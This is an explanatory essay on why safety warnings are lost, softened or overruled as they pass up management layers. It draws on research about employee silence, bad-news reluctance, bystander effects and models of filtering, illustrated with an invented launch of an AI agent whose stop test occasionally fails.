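# How Risk Concerns Travel Up Management Layers in Fast-Growing Technical Organisations

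## What has to happen for a warning to reach someone who can act on it?

In most organisations, the people who run the tests do not decide whether to launch. A test engineer may see a dangerous result when only an executive several levels higher, whom the engineer has never met, can delay the product. The managers between them hear the warning, judge it, and pass on some version of it or nothing. Researchers in management, economics and psychology have studied parts of this process, as have investigators of several well-known disasters.

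A *concern* is a belief held by someone in the organisation that a product, test or decision may cause serious harm. *Voice* means choosing to tell someone with more authority about a problem or idea. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) counts only voluntary communication as upward voice. If an engineer adds "I don't think we should ship this" to a required test report, the added line is voice but the rest of the report is not. *Who says there's a problem?* (MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) uses "prohibitive voice" for messages about things that could harm the organisation, as opposed to suggestions for improving it. All warnings, as the term is used here, are prohibitive voice, which employees see as especially risky.

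*Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority because nobody has settled it at the current level. Researchers who study failing projects use the same word for the habit of putting more money into a project despite signs that it is in trouble.

### One warning, five steps

In an invented example, a company is two weeks from releasing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a customer's computer without supervision. An engineer tests the stop button 200 times, and in three runs the agent keeps deleting files for several seconds after the button is pressed. Nobody knows why, and the test equipment may be at fault. The engineer reports to a team manager, the team manager to a director, and the director to a vice president, the only person who can move the launch date. The team manager and the director are both *middle managers*: they manage others and also report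 to a manager below the top executive.

Somebody first has to notice the problem. If 3 of 200 test runs fail, the success rate is 98.5 per cent. A dashboard that turns red only below 95 per cent will stay green, and nobody will open the log. The failures then go unreported because nobody knows about them, not because anyone hid them, so protecting people who speak up will not help.

After opening the log, the engineer has to tell someone, and the warning can fail here if the engineer stays silent or puts it so mildly that it hardly counts. MacMillan and colleagues gave 214 employees workplace scenarios and had them divide 100 points between sending their boss a message about a threat and sending one about an opportunity. Threats got 40 points on average. When asked for reasons, 54 per cent of those who answered stressed keeping messages positive, and 5 per cent stressed passing on concerns.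 This preference for reporting opportunities over threats works against the engineer's warning. However, the scenarios dealt with a routine software installation, so the figures don't show that employees would be willing to hide danger.

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken call this kind of silence *organisational silence* when members of an organisation generally withhold what they know about problems. They point out that top managers may not realise they lack information and may mistake the silence for consensus. The vice president in the example hears no objection from thirty engineers and assumes that all thirty agree.

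If the engineer speaks, the team manager has to work out what the news means. The manager has seen faulty test equipment before, assumes this is the same problem, and moves on. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) collects eleven cases from senior internal auditors in the Netherlands whose warnings about computer projects got no response. One manager told an auditor, "You have too much distance to be well informed." The paper also cites earlier research in which senior managers showed a strong tendency to disregard unfavourable information once a project neared completion, so a warning two weeks before launch is more likely to be dismissed.

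Who brings the message also seems to matter. In the second half of their study, MacMillan and colleagues showed leaders messages under the names of their own employees. Leaders took more interest in threats when the sender ranked high and was not close to them. The employees who felt closest to their leader gave threats less weight, although the researchers had expected them to give more. The leader analysis covers 44 people, so it is at most a hint, but it suggests that a manager with a loyal team may not be hearing much bad news from them.

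The fourth step is passing the concern further up. Each transfer from one person or level to the next is a *hop*, and two remain after the first conversation. The engineer wrote, "In 3 of 200 runs the agent kept deleting files after the stop. Cause unknown, could be the test equipment." The team manager's weekly note has "stop test: a few late responses, probably the equipment, looking into it". The director's launch summary has a single green row for the stop control. This is *filtering*, which means dropping, delaying, softening or summarising away part of a concern on its way up. It can happen without bad faith, since the team manager may believe everything the engineer wrote and still write one line because the form has no room for more. A manager can also *amplify* a concern by adding evidence, standing or urgency. Here the manager might rerun the test a thousand times, get a senior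 engineer to co-sign the result, and ask for a decision by Friday.

Some organisations have a *skip-level channel*, which lets staff reach someone above their own manager directly. The engineer could use it to write to the vice president, replacing three hops with one, but might choose not to. *Speaking up to higher-ups* (2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they named leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

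In the last step, the vice president, who now has an accurate account, decides whether to delay, restrict the release, or launch as planned. A failure at this step is a failure of judgement. The vice president understands the danger but gives it too little weight, or puts off the decision until the launch goes ahead by default.

### Unheard and overruled

A concern can be lost somewhere in the first four steps and never reach the person with authority, or that person can receive it and go ahead anyway. After a disaster, people tend to describe both cases as "the warnings were ignored".

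A warning about the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov reached some people with influence over the project half a year before launch, but apparently never reached others. The site opened in October 2013 and barely worked for its first weeks. A White House spokesman said afterwards that nobody had anticipated the scale of the problems. Yet according to press accounts gathered in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials learned of its contents in April. Some lawmakers, however, reported that Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track.

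Warnings that get lost on the way up need different remedies from warnings that are heard and overruled. An organisation that loses warnings needs fewer handoffs, more than one reporting route, and a way for the sender to find out how far the message got. None of that helps an engineer whose vice president has read the full account and decided to launch. That engineer needs a second body with the power to stop the launch, or at least a rule that the vice president must write down the reasons. But a review board can't act on a concern that was marked green in a status report two levels below it.

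It can be hard to tell a warning that never reached a manager from one that the manager disregarded. Sarens and Nuijten sort their cases into managers who did not hear, managers who ignored and managers who overruled, but some cases fall between these categories. One auditor's calls went unanswered until a colleague rang the same manager, who picked up within seconds. Another found that the project's steering committee would not discuss a critical note until it contained more recent information, and the note lost its force while the auditor gathered new data and held new interviews. A third formally delivered a warning to a risk director, who received it warmly in a prestigious office, and only later concluded, "I was just talking to a wall."

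The warning had also, in a sense, not arrived, because the project belonged to a subsidiary and the audit concerns had not yet reached head office. When they did, through the regular procedure, head office halted the project. A warning overruled at one level may therefore never have reached the next. The useful questions in any given case are who had the authority to act and whether the concern reached that person in a form its author would recognise.

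Overruling a warning can be the right decision. The vice president may know something the engineer does not, such as that the first release goes to only fifty customers, with full backups. In another of the Dutch cases, the auditors themselves let a payment-system change go ahead and monitored its risks closely during implementation.

### Why some filtering is necessary

Managers can't pass every concern up, because there are too many. *Whistleblowing* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees for 2025, using data from 4,052 organisations gathered by NAVEX, a company that sells systems for reporting misconduct. At that rate, a company of 10,000 would receive 165 formal reports a year, not counting remarks in meetings and comments on test logs.

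Many concerns are also wrong, or at least nobody can confirm them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* defines an allegation as a claim "the validity of which has not been established". NAVEX (2025) found that investigators substantiated between 42 and 47 per cent of reports at public companies, depending on the region. The share also varies widely by subject. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights*, only nine of 24 types of risk had substantiation rates above 50 per cent, but the rate for reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property was 83 per cent. These figures cover general workplace reports and give no rate for technical warnings like the engineer's, but they are evidence against assuming that most safety concerns are unfounded.

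An organisation can therefore err in two ways, by missing a real danger or by acting on a false alarm, and a change that reduces one error usually increases the other. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the arithmetic for companies choosing projects, and it carries over to warnings. Say that a manager passes on a real danger with probability *p*₁ and a false alarm with the lower probability *p*₂. If two managers in a row must both pass it on, a real danger gets through with probability *p*₁². If either of two managers can pass it on alone, the probability is *p*₁(2 − *p*₁). The same formulas hold for false alarms with *p*₂. With 80 per cent for real dangers and 30 per cent for false alarms, the results are these:

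| Who has to pass the concern on | Real dangers that get through | False alarms that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 80% | 30% |
| Two managers in a row | 64% | 9% |
| Three managers in a row | 51% | 3% |
| Either of two managers | 96% | 51% |

Three fairly good managers in a row lose half the real dangers, without any of them being timid or dishonest.

Which arrangement is better depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz show that it comes down to what one should do when two reviewers disagree. Let *a* be the share of concerns that are real, *x*₁ the harm avoided by acting on a real one, and *x*₂ the cost of acting on a false one. A single "yes" should be enough when

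*a* · *x*₁ · *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − *a*) · *x*₂ · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

If one concern in ten is real, and the managers are as good as those in the table, a second filter is worthwhile only when the harm avoided is less than about twelve times the harm done by a false alarm. The value of *x*₂ changes along the route. Telling the vice president about a false alarm takes perhaps an hour of the vice president's time, while delaying a launch over one may cost millions. The bar for passing a concern upward should therefore be well below the bar for acting on it, at least until the reader receives too many concerns to handle.

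The model assumes the managers' errors are independent, but two managers with the same deadline will tend to make the same mistake, so a second route adds less than the table implies. Sah and Stiglitz also leave out incentives, and they note that extra levels take extra time, which is scarce two weeks before a launch. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) later built both kinds of error into a theory of organisational reliability and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle.

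### Hindsight and selection in accident evidence

Much of the most detailed evidence on how warnings travel comes from inquiries into disasters, such as the 1986 loss of Challenger and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Investigators start with the disaster and trace the warnings that came before it. This gives them access to documents and testimony that ordinary researchers don't get, but it also distorts the picture of how warnings travel.

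People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Others were told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave that outcome higher odds instead. Over 24 such comparisons, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. It also changed which facts they thought important. Readers who believed the British had won thought it far more relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". People were largely unaware of the shift and overestimated what they would have known beforehand.

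After an accident, the engineer's note about three runs in 200 looks like the clue everybody missed, though at the time it was one of dozens of similar notes. Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that his hindsight research grew partly out of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. Critics had blamed commanders there for missing signals that were hard to pick out from a mass of irrelevant information. Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

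The strength of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One failure is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled. The other also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its null result in almost the same words, so the two may describe a single experiment. In contrast, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a stable effect, with average estimates of 61 per cent in hindsight and 50 per cent in foresight. The bias is probably real, and its size depends on the task. A related bias, especially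 relevant to overruled warnings, is that people rate the same decision worse when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues) found this by repeating a classic experiment with 692 people.

The other distortion is selection. Imagine that managers across an industry dismiss 300 concerns in a year, that 295 of these were mistaken, and that one of the remaining five ends in a disaster. The inquiry will describe that one warning, and dismissing it will look reckless. Nobody writes a report on the 295, or on the real dangers that managers fixed soon after hearing about them. Research outside accident inquiries has the same problem. The auditors in Sarens and Nuijten's study chose their own cases, and Sarens and Nuijten acknowledge that in none of them did the auditor turn out to be misinformed or the project succeed anyway. Such cases can show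 how a warning got lost or was rejected, but not how often that happens, because nobody counted the warnings that were handled correctly.

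## Why do people who see a risk not tell their manager?

People who see a risk keep quiet partly because they fear punishment, but also because they expect nothing to change, don't want to hurt someone, or assume a colleague will speak. Since silence leaves no memo for an inquiry to find, researchers mostly study it by asking people about it or by running small experiments in which somebody has bad news to deliver.

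*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large city university. They worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four recalled at least one time when they felt they couldn't tell a boss about something at work that mattered to them. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Fifteen had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, and fourteen about problems in how the organisation worked. A man at a not-for-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

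Most people gave several reasons:

| Reason for staying silent | People who gave it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
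| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

Fear of losing a job or a promotion is well down the list of reasons people give for staying silent. Milliken and colleagues suggest, in what they call speculative theory building, that people fear being labelled a "troublemaker" because coworkers then stop trusting them, leave them out of discussions and cooperate less. As a result, their work suffers, and later their careers. This can happen without any manager ordering it, so it would be hard to prevent with a policy against retaliation.

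The figure of 34 in 40 is easy to overinterpret because it counts anyone who had ever held back an important issue, including a complaint about pay. Someone who reported fifty faults but kept quiet once would count as silent. The sample was also small and fairly young, and people were describing their own past. Milliken and colleagues think this self-reporting makes the figure too low, if anything, since MBA students like to see themselves as outspoken.

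### How managers produce silence without asking for it

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) proposes a theory of why whole workforces go quiet. It begins with top managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates, whose criticism they tend to find less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. The other starting point is a set of beliefs these managers may never state: that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

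Because of these fears and beliefs, managers keep decisions at the top and build few ways for staff to comment. Day to day, when an employee objects to a change, the manager takes the objection for resistance to change. When managers do want an opinion, they ask people who probably agree with them. Employees notice this, talk about it with each other, and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Some then become less committed, which seems to confirm what the managers believed about them.

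Employees can be wrong to conclude that speaking up is punished. Morrison and Milliken describe a person who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues assume that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and people come to believe that critics get punished. Executives may therefore hear about very few problems even when they are right that nobody has ever suffered for raising one.

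The 2003 interviews support the part of the theory about employees. Several people had learned to stay silent by watching others, including a woman in advertising who said, "I have seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns". But Milliken and colleagues did not interview the managers, so their data can't show whether top managers' fear of feedback led to the silence. Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be worse in companies that have many levels or hire top managers from outside. They also expect shared beliefs to form more easily where membership is stable, so a company that is hiring fast only partly fits the theory.

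Later research put more weight on power. Morrison, See and Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that they found a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. IEDP's summary of the same work, *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, adds that the effect was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input, so an immediate manager has some room to counter what employees learn from the wider organisation.

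### Bad news is hard to deliver even to a stranger

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when no boss is involved. Psychologists call this the *mum effect*, after experiments by Rosen and Tesser that began in 1970. In the first one, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, participants believed they were there to compare deodorants. While they worked, they learned that an absent participant should phone home for either very good or very bad news. That person, who was secretly working with the researchers, then walked in.

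*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a study in which 35 of the 36 participants mentioned that there was a message. Of those with good news, 82 per cent said that it was good, but only 26 per cent of those with bad news said that it was bad, even after the other person asked what else they knew. An engineer does much the same by telling a manager "you might want to look at the stop test" without mentioning that the agent went on deleting files.

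In a follow-up experiment in 1972, participants had a message for someone who was out of the room, and either that person or a bystander came back in. With a bystander, 85 per cent of participants passed on the message and said whether the news was good or bad. With the person the news concerned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the same holds at work, an engineer will discuss failed runs freely over lunch but hesitate to mention them to the manager whose launch depends on them, so a whole team could know about a problem that its manager has never heard of.

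Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Bond and Anderson had participants give another person test results, with some believing that the person could see them through a two-way mirror. Participants took longer to give bad results than good ones only if they thought they were visible, which suggests people hesitate to look considerate. Dibble (2017) found something different in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, which asked 309 students to imagine knowing a close friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and students were no more reluctant when the friend asked in person than by text or email.

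A manager is usually somewhere between a stranger and a close friend, so people at work probably worry both about how they will look and about how the boss will feel. Hiding the sender's name helps with the first worry but does less for the second. One woman in the 2003 interviews liked her boss and would not go over his head because "He'll feel like I am snitching on him."

Participants in Rosen and Tesser's experiments, and in Dibble's imagined one, could keep the news to themselves. Head and colleagues instead told 35 students playing middle managers to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. They expected the students to put bad news in a memo, but the students delivered it face to face more often than by phone or in writing. This is little direct evidence about warnings, because the news was travelling down the hierarchy and the students did not have the option of withholding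 it. But Head and colleagues think the explicit instruction may be one reason their students behaved differently. Clear duties may also matter when news travels up. In Fulk and Mani's 1986 survey of more than 300 employees at a public utility, as summarised by The Decision Lab, people who were unsure what their role required distorted more of what they told their supervisors. A tester whose job description includes reporting every failed stop does not have to decide whether reporting one is part of the job.

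### Unwritten rules about speaking up

Some silence doesn't follow from any weighing of risks. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation and then a survey, to examine beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The blog From the pages, in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of them:

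- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up will have bad consequences for you.

The rule about solid data particularly harms early warnings. The engineer with three odd runs out of 200 has no explanation or fix and may wait for both, by which time the launch may have happened. The rule about not going over the boss's head weakens skip-level channels, because people may still feel that using one is disloyal even after the company announces it.

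Employees may hold these beliefs even if their manager did nothing to cause them. Researchers have proposed that people learn them early in life and so bring them to a new job. Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2022) surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations and found that the beliefs were also shared within teams and across whole organisations. The beliefs helped explain why people stayed silent even after the researchers controlled for how open employees thought their managers were. A manager's openness may therefore not be enough if nobody says explicitly that incomplete evidence is welcome.

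### When everybody already knows

In the 2003 interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had held something back thought their colleagues also knew about the issue and were just as uneasy about raising it. One man at an electronics firm said that all his colleagues were frustrated with a system that didn't work properly, and that nobody in Texas was responding.

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, found that each person was less willing to raise a problem when more people knew about it. Their idea comes from emergencies, in which a bystander may not help because others could. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults (Maryland Smith Research, *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). The effect held after the researchers controlled for whether people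 felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference.

People also stay silent because they assume someone else will speak, even when they neither fear their manager nor think speaking up is futile. Hussain and colleagues argue that this is especially likely when an employee's peers get on well with their managers, because each person can then expect someone with better access to raise the concern. A good atmosphere therefore does not remove this cause of silence, and a popular team manager may be at more risk of it than a feared one.

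Whether a widely known problem is more likely to reach management than one known to a single person depends on how much each person's willingness to speak drops as more people know. If one person knows and has a 50 per cent chance of speaking, the chance that the manager hears is 50 per cent. If ten people know and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, it falls to about 40 per cent. The calculations for ten people assume that they decide independently, which colleagues who talk to each other do not. Still, an executive who assumes that one of the thirty people who saw a test log would have reported a problem is making the same assumption that keeps those people quiet.

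### Voice and silence are not simple opposites

*Psychological safety* is the shared belief in a team that no one will be punished or humiliated for speaking up. A 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, by the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson, made it a standard idea in research on teams. Teams with more psychological safety showed more "learning behaviour", such as asking for help and talking about errors. Many companies have since treated psychological safety as the main way to get employees to speak up.

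A lively team meeting is poor evidence that nobody is holding back a concern. On any single issue a person either speaks or doesn't, but over months and many issues the same person can speak often and also withhold a lot. An engineer might file ten bug reports a week and never mention the one result that would delay the launch. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people speak and how much they withhold.

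Voice and silence also had different main predictors. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a detailed summary of the 162-paper analysis, compares the belief that speaking up would have an impact with the belief that it was safe. Impact accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in voice that the analysis could explain, and safety for 28 per cent. For silence, safety accounted for 85 per cent of the explained variation and impact for 11 per cent. Much of the difference between people may remain unexplained.

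Sherf and colleagues then followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Beliefs about safety and impact predicted later behaviour, but behaviour did not predict later beliefs. This seems to conflict with Morrison and Milliken's suggestion that silence may deepen people's sense of futility, although six months may be too short for that effect to appear.

### Would people keep quiet about a serious danger?

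Little of this research deals with serious technical risk. The 2003 interviews had categories for pay, harassment and conflict with co-workers but none for safety. The experiments on bad news used phone messages and exam marks. Much of the rest relies on questionnaires in which the same employee rates both the workplace and their own silence, so someone unhappy at work may rate both negatively. Hussain and colleagues avoid part of this problem by running experiments, but they used students and imagined scenarios.

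*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 84 studies and 34,975 people, found more burnout among people who were more silent, and a weaker link between burnout and speaking up. Silence might contribute to burnout, or exhausted people may lack the energy to raise problems. In either case, the link doesn't show how often people withhold warnings about danger.

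Some people who would let a complaint about pay go surely do speak up when lives or customers' data are at stake. But a serious warning also gives the speaker more to fear, because it is a harsher criticism of the manager's project and more expensive to act on. Most dangers also do not look serious when somebody first has to decide whether to mention them. The engineer in the example has three strange test runs and a suspicion about the equipment. Deciding whether to report them feels like the everyday choices these studies describe, so the findings probably apply better to early, ambiguous warnings than to obvious emergencies.

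### What answers fear, and what answers futility

Employees who stay silent out of fear need protection. Milliken and colleagues propose routes outside the normal hierarchy, such as an ombudsman, an independent person who hears concerns in confidence. They also suggest that companies call people who speak up courageous, so that employees stop fearing how they will be labelled. Morrison and Milliken add anonymous channels and rewards for employees who bring risky information. Anonymity has limits in technical work, though, because if only one engineer ran the stop test, everyone will know who sent the warning. That engineer's protection then depends on the manager's reaction, which colleagues will be watching.

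Protection alone will not persuade employees to speak up if they think the message will go nowhere. A man in the entertainment industry told Milliken and colleagues, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?" Such employees need evidence that warnings have effects. According to Psych Safety, the measures Sherf and colleagues recommend include visible follow-through on suggestions. In the example, the team manager could tell the engineer by Thursday who has read the report and what they decided. A refusal with reasons is better than no answer, because the engineer learns that the concern arrived and can correct a misunderstanding.

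Measures that protect people who report risks can conflict with measures that show them speaking up works. An anonymous form that allows no reply protects the sender, but the sender never finds out what happened and may not bother next time. A channel that lets the recipient reply without learning the sender's name avoids this. Publicly praising a change that came from a warning shows that speaking up works, but it can also expose the person who gave the warning.

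Neither remedy deals with the bystander effect, which persisted even when people felt safe and expected to be heard. The simplest measure is to make one named person responsible for reporting each kind of test failure, while leaving everyone else free to report it too. All of these proposals are inferences from interviews, correlations and small experiments. They are easy enough to try, and a company could check them by following known test failures and counting how many its managers hear about.

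## How do middle managers filter or amplify what they are told?

An employee who speaks up hands the concern to a manager who also has a boss and a deadline. In the stop-button example, the engineer's "cause unknown" became "probably the equipment" in the team manager's note and then a green row in the director's launch summary. The reason for the changes isn't clear from the documents alone. The team manager may have wanted to look competent, had room for only one line, thought the launch should go ahead anyway, or seen no point in reporting a problem that nobody had time to fix. Researchers have studied each of these explanations, which call for different remedies.

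### Ambition and powerful sponsors

A concern about a team's product also reflects on the team's manager. In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read studied 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and a direct subordinate, at three large companies. Both ranked the problems in the subordinate's job by difficulty, and Read took a close match as a sign that the subordinate had been reporting accurately. The more eager subordinates were for promotion, the less closely the rankings matched. Subordinates who trusted their superior reported more accurately, but trust did not eliminate the effect of ambition. The measure is rough, because a poor match could also mean that the superior had not been listening.

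Later research on software projects has similar findings. In a survey of about 250 people described in an MIT Sloan Management Review article, those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport a project's status. Carrier Management (2014), summarising the 14 studies behind that article, reports that subordinates are less inclined to be accurate when they see the project's leader as powerful. Companies that put a senior executive in charge of a major project to make sure it gets attention may therefore receive less accurate reports about it. Entrepreneur's *Yes Men*, based on the same research, adds that people were less willing to tell the truth about a project that was the "brainchild" of a senior manager who had repeatedly championed it. A company's most prominent launch may therefore get the most flattering reports.

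The timing of the consequences makes this worse. A team manager who reports the failed stops faces an awkward meeting and perhaps a missed date this week. If the manager says nothing, any consequences come later and may fall on someone else.

### Summaries that leave out the doubt

A manager who filters in good faith may be doing what James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), called *uncertainty absorption*, which means drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. Readers further up can't check the reasoning and have to trust whoever did it.

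Suppose the team manager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the test equipment is at fault and reports "probably the equipment", which is an honest summary. The director has forty such lines to review, reads "probably" as "this is being handled", and marks the row green. The record no longer shows the 20 per cent chance that the agent really does keep deleting customers' files, although neither manager rejected that possibility.

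A columnist in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, described a similar case. A team reported serious political challenges. The project manager summarised this as the team finding the project challenging, and the next manager's version, which reached the chief information officer, was that the team enjoyed the challenges it faced. The columnist suspected both managers of deliberately making the news sound better, and called the result a "green shift" from red through yellow to green. But each version is close enough to the previous one that a manager could write it without feeling dishonest.

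### Managers who want a different decision

Sometimes a manager fully understands a concern but wants less done about it than the executive would. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a decision-maker with somewhat different goals. They showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender never reports exactly what he or she knows, but divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in.

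A numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the vice president wants a response that matches it. The team manager, whose team would bear the delay, always wants a response 10 points lower. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. If the vice president believed exact figures, the manager would report 50 when the truth was 60. Knowing this, the vice president would add 10 to every figure, the manager would then subtract more, and exact figures would soon become meaningless.

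A manager can still report honestly using two rough labels, "fine" for dangers below 70 and "serious" for those above. The vice president assumes the average of each range, and so responds at 35 to "fine" and at 85 to "serious". A manager who sees a danger of exactly 70 wants a response of 60, which is halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by switching labels. Below 70 the manager prefers the response to "fine", and above 70 the response to "serious", so the manager has no reason to mislabel a danger. But the vice president can't tell a danger of 5 from one of 65, because the manager calls both "fine".

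If the manager wants a response only 5 points lower than the executive does, the manager can use three labels, with boundaries at about 53 and 87. If the gap is 25 points or more, the manager can't convey anything useful. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full disclosure is possible when interests are identical, and talk conveys nothing when they are directly opposed. So an executive can learn more by reducing the harm a delay does to the manager's team than by demanding more detailed reports.

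The model assumes that the manager knows the true danger, reports once, and can say anything without being caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists also study the opposite case, in which people can withhold information but not fake it. A raw test log is closer to that case. A vice president who knows that every stop test produces a log has reason to ask what the log contains if a summary arrives without it. Attaching the engineer's original note and data would help against both careless and self-interested summaries.

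### No time and no authority

*Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* (Sherf, Tangirala and Venkataramani, 2019) proposes that many managers don't ask for input because they couldn't act on it, whereas many people assume that managers avoid bad news because it threatens them. The researchers expected managers to invite input when they had enough control to change things in their teams and looked beyond the short term. Both conditions matter because change tends to cause disruption now and bring benefits later. According to Maryland Smith's *Why Your Boss Can't Hear You* (2019), experiments with 160 students and 424 working adults, followed by two surveys of employees paired with their managers, supported the theory. The researchers describe managers without authority as mere "go-betweens".

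UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains the reasoning with an imaginary manager called Alex. When Alex asks for input, people expect Alex to act on it, so if Alex lacks the power to, it may seem better not to ask. The team manager in the stop-button example also lacks this power, because only the vice president can move the launch date. The studies measured whether managers ask for input, not whether they pass on warnings they receive. Still, a manager who expects nothing to come of a concern has little reason to write it up.

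Confidence can have a similar effect. UNC Executive Development describes research in which confident managers often asked employees for less feedback than insecure managers did, apparently because they saw no need to look further. When confident managers considered what someone else might see, they became the most likely to ask. The question "What would we see if it weren't the equipment this time?" might be enough to make a team manager who has seen faulty test equipment five times consider another explanation.

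Executives tend to blame misreporting on poor ethics, according to Carrier Management, although optimism, working climate and culture also contribute. A reprimand might deter a manager who hid failures to protect a promotion. It would not help a manager who summarised them in good faith, and a manager who had no authority to act might stop asking as a result.

### How losses add up along a chain

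Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic for managers in a row applies to a chain of any length. If each of *k* managers passes a concern on with probability *p*, it gets through with probability *p*ᵏ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.7, about half of all concerns would reach the vice president through the two managers in the example. With four managers, about a quarter would. This loss is one reason to worry about the layers that growing companies add.

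A second channel that works with probability *q*, independently of the chain, raises the probability of arrival to

1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)(1 − *q*).

The concern now fails to arrive only if both routes fail. With *p* = 0.7 and a second channel that works only half the time, the results are these:

| Managers in between | Chain alone | Chain plus second channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
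| 3 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Without the second channel, all four managers would have to improve from 0.7 to about 0.89 to reach 0.62, and adding a mediocre second channel may well be easier than that.

The formula covers only concerns that somebody has already raised. It assumes that each concern arrives either whole or not at all, so it doesn't account for managers who soften a concern before passing it on. It also gives every manager the same probability, *p*, of passing a concern on. If managers differ, their individual probabilities have to be multiplied together, so if one manager passes on only one concern in ten, the chance of a concern reaching the top is at most 10 per cent.

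Like Sah and Stiglitz's model, the formula also assumes that managers decide independently, and this is probably its weakest point. Suppose half of all concerns are routine and half are unwelcome. Each manager passes on a routine concern with probability 0.9 and an unwelcome one with probability 0.5, so the average is still 0.7. After four managers, 66 per cent of the routine concerns arrive, but only 6 per cent of the unwelcome ones. Overall, 36 per cent get through, which is more than the formula's 24 per cent, but nine out of ten of those are routine. An executive who sees a steady flow of reported problems could wrongly conclude that the route works.

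Shared failures always reduce the benefit of a second channel. In the bottom row of the table, the chain delivers 24 per cent of concerns and the second channel 50 per cent. Together they deliver 62 per cent if they fail independently, but only 50 per cent if the second channel delivers every concern that the chain does. If both deliver 24 per cent and fail on the same concerns, the second channel adds nothing. Failures can be shared when both channels end with the same director, or when the people in both trust the same dashboard.

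### Biased status reports in software projects

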